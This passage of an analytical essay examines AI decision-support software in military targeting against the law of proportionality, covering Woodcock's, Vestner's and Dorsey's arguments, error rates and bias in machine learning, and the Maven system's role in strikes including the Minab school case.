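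Woodcock's point about shared standards is harder to answer. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that their judgments about the proportionality of targeted killings responded to legally relevant facts, so software could probably learn to predict what experts would decide. But commanders also change the standard when they question one another's decisions. A model trained on ten years of approved strikes would keep applying the standards of those years, including any that were too lax. If thousands of officers then consulted the same model, its answers could become the standard for what is reasonable. Better technology would not remove that risk, and might increase it by making the answers more persuasive.

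### Valuing human life

Woodcock's remaining argument, which is both moral and legal, is that proportionality requires someone to value human life. Woodcock supports this reading with the Martens Clause, which first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899 and is now in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

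The legal force of the Martens Clause is uncertain. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but would not hold the weapons unlawful on that basis alone. Woodcock therefore uses it to help interpret the proportionality rule. On this interpretation, the person who decides whether harm is excessive must be able to grasp what a death means, which people can do because they are sentient and mortal. Woodcock quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality".

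No advance in software between 2018 and 2026 affects this argument. A language model can describe the family in the cellar movingly, but it has no life of its own to lose. The Asser Institute (2023), summarizing the article, says that decision-support systems "currently" lack the capacity for the necessary judgments, but the moral objection would still apply if they gained it.

This argument, however, has the least bearing on software that only advises, because the commander who receives the recommendation is sentient and mortal, and can still value the lives at stake. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asks only that humans endorse such judgments, which a commander could do after reading a recommendation and thinking about it. Woodcock must therefore show that the recommendation leaves the commander too little to decide. That is plausible if the screen shows only "proportionate: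 87 per cent", but much less so if the software sets out the strongest case against the strike and leaves the conclusion to the staff.

### Programmed limits

Some scholars had earlier been more hopeful about putting proportionality into software. According to Woodcock, Sassóli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, thought that advances in technology might make it possible to develop criteria and program them into weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, suggested conservative or adjustable limits on collateral damage. A commander might set a weapon to attack a rocket store if no more than two civilian deaths were expected, but a lorry only if none were. People would make the value judgment beforehand, and the machine would only check the limit.

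A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that programmers of autonomous weapons need not foresee every situation, because the legal test is whether a commander's decision to deploy the weapon was lawful given what was known at the time. This answers the objection that war is too varied to program for. But a numerical limit is still not a proportionality assessment, since even one death may be excessive if the rockets are obsolete. A low limit is useful as an additional safeguard, and Woodcock's argument counts against it only if the limit replaces the assessment.

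### Vestner's prediction

Sassóli also thought that AI might make IHL clearer. Tobias Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, developed this idea into a detailed prediction, first in the 2024 working paper and then in a book chapter, Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*. Software needs precise settings, so armed forces will have to define terms that the treaty leaves open. They might decide, for example, that 80 per cent certainty about a target amounts to an absence of doubt. Vestner expects predefined levels of probability to replace the reasonable commander's judgment, and allies to share their settings. Officers may then apply the same definitions even when not using AI.

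Vestner cites the 2022 weighting model, which Woodcock helped to write, as a clear case of a trend that Woodcock's article warns against. The model is weak evidence, because it shows what programmers can do, not what armed forces have adopted. The prediction is still a problem for Woodcock, who holds that commanders' practice shapes what counts as reasonable. If so, commanders who routinely follow software will change that standard. To call the result a distortion of the law, Woodcock needs a legal limit that practice cannot change. The best candidate is the treaty's requirement that someone assess each attack. The Martens Clause could support reading the requirement as such a limit, but could not establish that reading alone.

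Language models also weaken Vestner's prediction. Armed forces can ask one about the warehouse before anyone has defined "excessive" or chosen a value for *p*. Its training will still influence how heavily it weighs civilian deaths, but no ministry will have to state or defend that weight. The law of targeting could then become more mechanical without gaining the clarity Vestner expects. For a lawyer reviewing the system, that would be worse than a formula with a visible mistake.

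### Dorsey's use of the argument

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey has taken Woodcock's argument furthest, first in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note published by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, and then in a journal article in December 2025. Dorsey borrows Woodcock's term "choice architectures" for the ways software presents options and so influences decisions. Dorsey also repeats Woodcock's warning that designers use AI to smooth over "friction points" in human judgment, the moments when someone might stop and object.

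Dorsey adds a history in which AI is the latest stage. During the Vietnam War, American officials measured progress with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on matters such as enemy presence. Subjective reports and manipulated data made the scores misleading. The United States later used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. Although these values were not meant to define what was lawful, Dorsey argues that they influenced what commanders regarded as acceptable, because a strike expected to kill nine people looks routine when the limit is ten. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey thinks they still influence military practice.

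This history makes the argument less dependent on the technical limits of machine learning, since a number on a form can discourage judgment without any software. It also makes AI harder to treat as the source of the problem. Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll, on whom Dorsey draws, argue in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that proportionality thinking and AI are both built on cost-benefit analysis. If they are right, recommendation software reinforces a kind of reasoning already present in the rule, and Woodcock overstates the contrast between legal judgment and calculation.

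Dorsey cites studies in which language models missed subtle meanings and performed worse after compression, and concludes that AI can inform but never replace human judgment in proportionality assessments. This argument is less convincing, because such studies cannot show what AI will never be able to do. Dorsey's point about the order of the legal duties is stronger. Precautions come first, so if a smaller bomb would have spared the flats, software that approves the warehouse strike at 6 against 7 may have assessed the wrong strike. Kwik and colleagues include a separate test for minimising harm for this reason, but a system that gives only a verdict on proportionality would lack one.

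Dorsey's main remedy is to build time for legal deliberation into the targeting process, with points where people must examine a recommendation before the attack can proceed. Dorsey also recommends that commanders train by comparing past cases, including by checking the harm that staff expected against the harm that occurred. These measures would be worthwhile even if the software gave excellent advice, but armed forces would lose some of the speed they buy the software for.

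## Software that supplies the facts for an attack decision

With an information system, the commander still decides whether the expected harm is excessive, so Woodcock's argument that recommendation systems are unfit for purpose does not rule it out. In the article on proportionality, Woodcock asks how such a system might distort the facts before anyone weighs them. The main example is software that reports civilian presence in an area. Commanders could use it to estimate how many civilians an attack might harm, and to tell which of the people present are fighters or civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. If the software wrongly labels a farmer a fighter, the farmer may become a target and will not be counted among the expected civilian deaths.

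### Reliability

Machine-learning programs usually perform best on data similar to their training data. Developers often test a program on examples held back from the same collection, so a good score may not predict how well it will work in a district with different clothes, buildings or weather. Woodcock doubts that armed forces can afford to collect and label examples of every situation they might meet. An enemy can also fool the software on purpose. Woodcock cites a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle.

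As the earlier example of a district showed, a high accuracy figure can mislead, and the problem grows as fighters become rarer. In an invented example, 20 of the 1,000 people living in an area are fighters, and the system catches 90 per cent of fighters and clears 95 per cent of civilians. It flags 18 fighters and 49 civilians, so only 27 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent, which is lower than the 98 per cent a program would achieve by flagging nobody.

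If ten of the flagged people met in one house, the screen would show ten fighters and no civilians, but about seven of the ten would probably be civilians. The system is much more reliable when it clears someone, because 931 of the 933 it clears are civilians. If unfamiliar clothing reduced the share of civilians it clears from 95 to 90 per cent, it would flag 98 civilians, and only about 16 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters.

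### The wolf and the snow

In the interview with the University of Amsterdam, Woodcock describes a program that was "very successful" at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs but turned out to be relying only on the snow in the background. The example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. The three computer scientists deliberately created this flaw by training the program on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

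To test whether people would notice, they showed ten of the program's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the program to work in the real world, and 12 said it might be using the snow or background. The researchers then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Only three students still trusted the program, and 25 mentioned the snow.

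People who retell the story tend to leave out that the flaw was planted. A UC Irvine report on a talk by Singh, for example, describes a student's classifier that at first "seemed to work". The experiment shows that people with relevant training can miss a crude flaw and that a good explanation can reveal it, which is more encouraging about opacity than Woodcock's version suggests. Because the flaw was planted, the experiment is not evidence that programs in ordinary use make this mistake.

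Such explanations also have faults. LIME hides parts of a picture to see whether the prediction changes, but *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that replacing snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The paper therefore questions whether LIME showed how much the snow mattered in the well-known husky picture. But the wolf classifier's reliance on snow was also plain from its predictions on the 60 photographs.

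Ribeiro and colleagues also report a result that supports Woodcock's point about test accuracy much better. A program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0 per cent on posts held back from the same collection, but 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects, not much better than guessing. It had learned to use details such as authors' names, which were useless elsewhere and which nobody had added deliberately to mislead it. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6 per cent on the original test and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so a buyer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the program that did worse on the web pages.

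### Bias in data and in users

Data can reflect the prejudices of the people who collected it, labelling can add others, and a program can exaggerate both as it compresses the data into patterns. The University of Amsterdam interview gives the example of a middle-aged man walking down a road, whom AI is more likely to identify as a target than a woman on the same road. Soldiers make this mistake too, but Woodcock is concerned that software repeats it systematically while looking neutral, which makes it harder to contest.

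The article applies this worry to "signature" targeting, in which armed forces treated patterns of behaviour as grounds for attack. They might target men of a certain age who carried arms in a particular area, with no other link to the fighting. Woodcock considers the legality of such attacks dubious in any case. If old records list the victims as fighters, a program trained on them can learn the same pattern. Deleting "carries a weapon" from the data may not help, because the program can use a substitute, such as the roads that armed men tend to take. An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem either, because a test that uses the same records counts the repeated mistakes as correct answers.

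Users can add their own errors by trusting the software too much, looking only for information that confirms its output, or losing skills they no longer practise. In the invented example, if a second check were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, about 87 per cent of the people flagged twice would be fighters, up from 27 per cent after the first check. If an analyst merely agreed with the screen, the figure would stay at 27 per cent, even though every case would be recorded as reviewed by a person.

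### Opacity

Commanders have to decide how relevant a piece of information is and how much weight to give it, which is hard if nobody can say why the software produced it. Woodcock's minimum is a basic grasp of how the system operates, an explanation of why it produced the particular output, and a justification of how the commander used that output. Woodcock does not expect commanders to understand every technical detail.

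Commanders can ask an intelligence officer what the officer saw and when, even though they cannot observe the officer's reasoning directly either. A language model can also state reasons, but they may not be the real ones, so the second item on Woodcock's list may be more than current technology can reliably provide. Independent evidence can sometimes make up for this. If software reports that the flats across from the warehouse are empty, recent drone footage of washing on the balconies is a good reason to doubt the report, however the software reached it. Footage is less help in checking the label "fighter", because a man's legal status may not be visible from the air.

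Investigators and courts also need to reconstruct the decision afterwards, but armed forces may not keep the necessary records. According to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. US Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Keeping a log would help with this problem, which advances in explaining neural networks would not solve.

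### When people still decide

In the thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, which treats these problems more broadly, Woodcock argues that people may keep the capacity to decide while technology affects the "choice architectures" in which they do so. Woodcock also argues that machine learning can change legal assessments by putting facts in a new context, bringing numbers into qualitative standards, and reshaping legal categories through statistical patterns.

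The warehouse strike illustrates all three. A report that men carry boxes into the building every morning could describe labourers at work or fighters moving rockets. If the software presents it beside a map of earlier attacks, the staff will think of fighters first, even though every fact on the screen is true. If each man also has a score, the staff may stop asking whether they have done everything feasible to verify his status and ask only whether 80 per cent is enough. After months of this, "civilian" may come to mean a person with a low score. The interview makes a similar point, that people may interpret "civilian" and "soldier" in new ways when AI keeps classifying individuals as one or the other.

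The change in categories would be the hardest to correct, because officers can adjust a wrong score only if they still have an idea of what a civilian is that doesn't depend on the software.

### Reasonable mistakes

Under the standard of the reasonable military commander, mistaking a civilian for a fighter does not necessarily break the law. In the University of Amsterdam interview, Woodcock warns that errors by AI could come to count as reasonable mistakes. Because a commander cannot foresee when an opaque system will fail, each resulting death might be excusable, even though some errors are a normal part of how the system works and the overall harm is systematic.

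But a known error rate can make reliance on a system unreasonable. In the invented example, the commander cannot tell which of the 67 flagged people are civilians, but can know that most of them are. Attacking someone solely because the system flagged them would be unreasonable and would violate the duty to treat people as civilians in case of doubt. If that person turned out to be a civilian, the commander could not defend the attack by saying that this particular error was unforeseeable.

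Woodcock's warning is stronger when the system is more accurate. Suppose 95 of every 100 people it flags are fighters. Woodcock notes that IHL does not expressly set a maximum failure rate. Many commanders would welcome an informant who was right that often. In 1,000 attacks, each on one flagged person, about 50 civilians would die, and a court might find each decision reasonable.

Informants make mistakes too, but one piece of software can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. If it mistakes farmers carrying tools for armed men, attacks that rely on it will keep killing farmers. Once an armed force has discovered the pattern, it can hardly call the next such death unforeseeable, which gives it a reason not to look for such patterns. Lawyers can counter this by treating the software's error rate in current conditions as part of the information reasonably available to a commander.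 A commander who could have asked for that rate but relied on a test score would then have a much weaker excuse. Woodcock's own remedy is checks and balances that make commanders aware of the risks of the system they are using.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System offers a test of this account. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Palantir's platform combines feeds from drones, radar and satellites, while algorithms trained on such images detect objects. The Pentagon introduced the algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Woodcock's terms Maven both informs and recommends. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. In the first 24 hours of that war, which began on 28 February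 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The published accuracy figures support Woodcock on reliability. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine, which illustrates Woodcock's point better than the wolf example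 does. These figures describe earlier models and may understate what Maven can do now.

A correct detection can also mislead. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi reports, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died and the third, known as Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. Maven's detection of the vehicle would count as a success in a test of object detection, but the legal question was who was inside.

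Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where deaths rose after its introduction. Policy changes contributed to the rise, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, so the figures cannot show that Maven caused it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Accounts conflict on AI's role in the strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick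 thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data.

Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), an internal Pentagon inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, and how much AI contributed remains unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person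 made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true, and they fit Woodcock's claim that people can still make the decision while receiving the facts in a misleading form. They fit the worry about opacity less well, because an old database entry is not opaque in the way a neural network's output can be, and staff could have checked it against a recent photograph. The case also illustrates both sides of the argument about reasonable mistakes. The reviewers' error may look reasonable if judged only by what was on the screen, but the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also requires asking whether they could have obtained a newer image.

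The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) recalled that the United States called its 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility a "tragic incident" and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians a "tragic mistake", and she predicted similar official words for Minab. A UN mission has since found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. An error in an AI-assisted attack is therefore not automatically accepted as reasonable, at least outside the armed force that made it.

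### Evidence on over-trust

Measuring how often officers trust software too much requires more than reports about one strike. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested trust in algorithms with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment could measure both over-reliance on the algorithm and unjustified distrust of it. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

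This is some evidence that military education helps, and it counts against assuming that officers will automatically accept what the software shows them. But the cadets were students answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, not tired officers at war. They may also still have had the bias, even though they did better than the public. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-trusted automation more often when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds in targeting, better software will make fewer mistakes, but its users will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

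Distrusting a system can also cause deaths. According to the same paper, in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. Officers therefore need to know in which conditions a system tends to be right, and a general instruction to be sceptical of machines would not be enough.

### Room to hesitate

Woodcock wants commanders to have "space to hesitate" before difficult decisions, so that they can draw on knowledge, experience, intuition and values. She fears that the speed of AI will take that space away. Maven's speed makes this a practical concern. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. She also says that the ability to cross-check is declining.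 The higher figure averages one target every 17 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spends on a target, because many teams work at once and can prepare targets well before a war.

The number of people involved may matter as much as the time. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Losing many of those staff probably does no harm, because their work was routine. But if legal reasoning takes place partly in conversation, as Woodcock holds, a much smaller staff also has fewer people who might remember that a building has become a school.

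Armed forces may not spend the time that software saves on such checks either. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who spoke to O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, said they use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. By the end of the Iran war's first month, 13,000 targets had been struck.

Delay is dangerous when rockets are about to hit a town, and Woodcock does not say in the interview how much hesitation is enough. Extra time also achieves little if officers spend it rereading the same screen. At Minab, another hour with the old record might have changed nothing, but a current photograph could have shown the new walls and the separate entrance within minutes.
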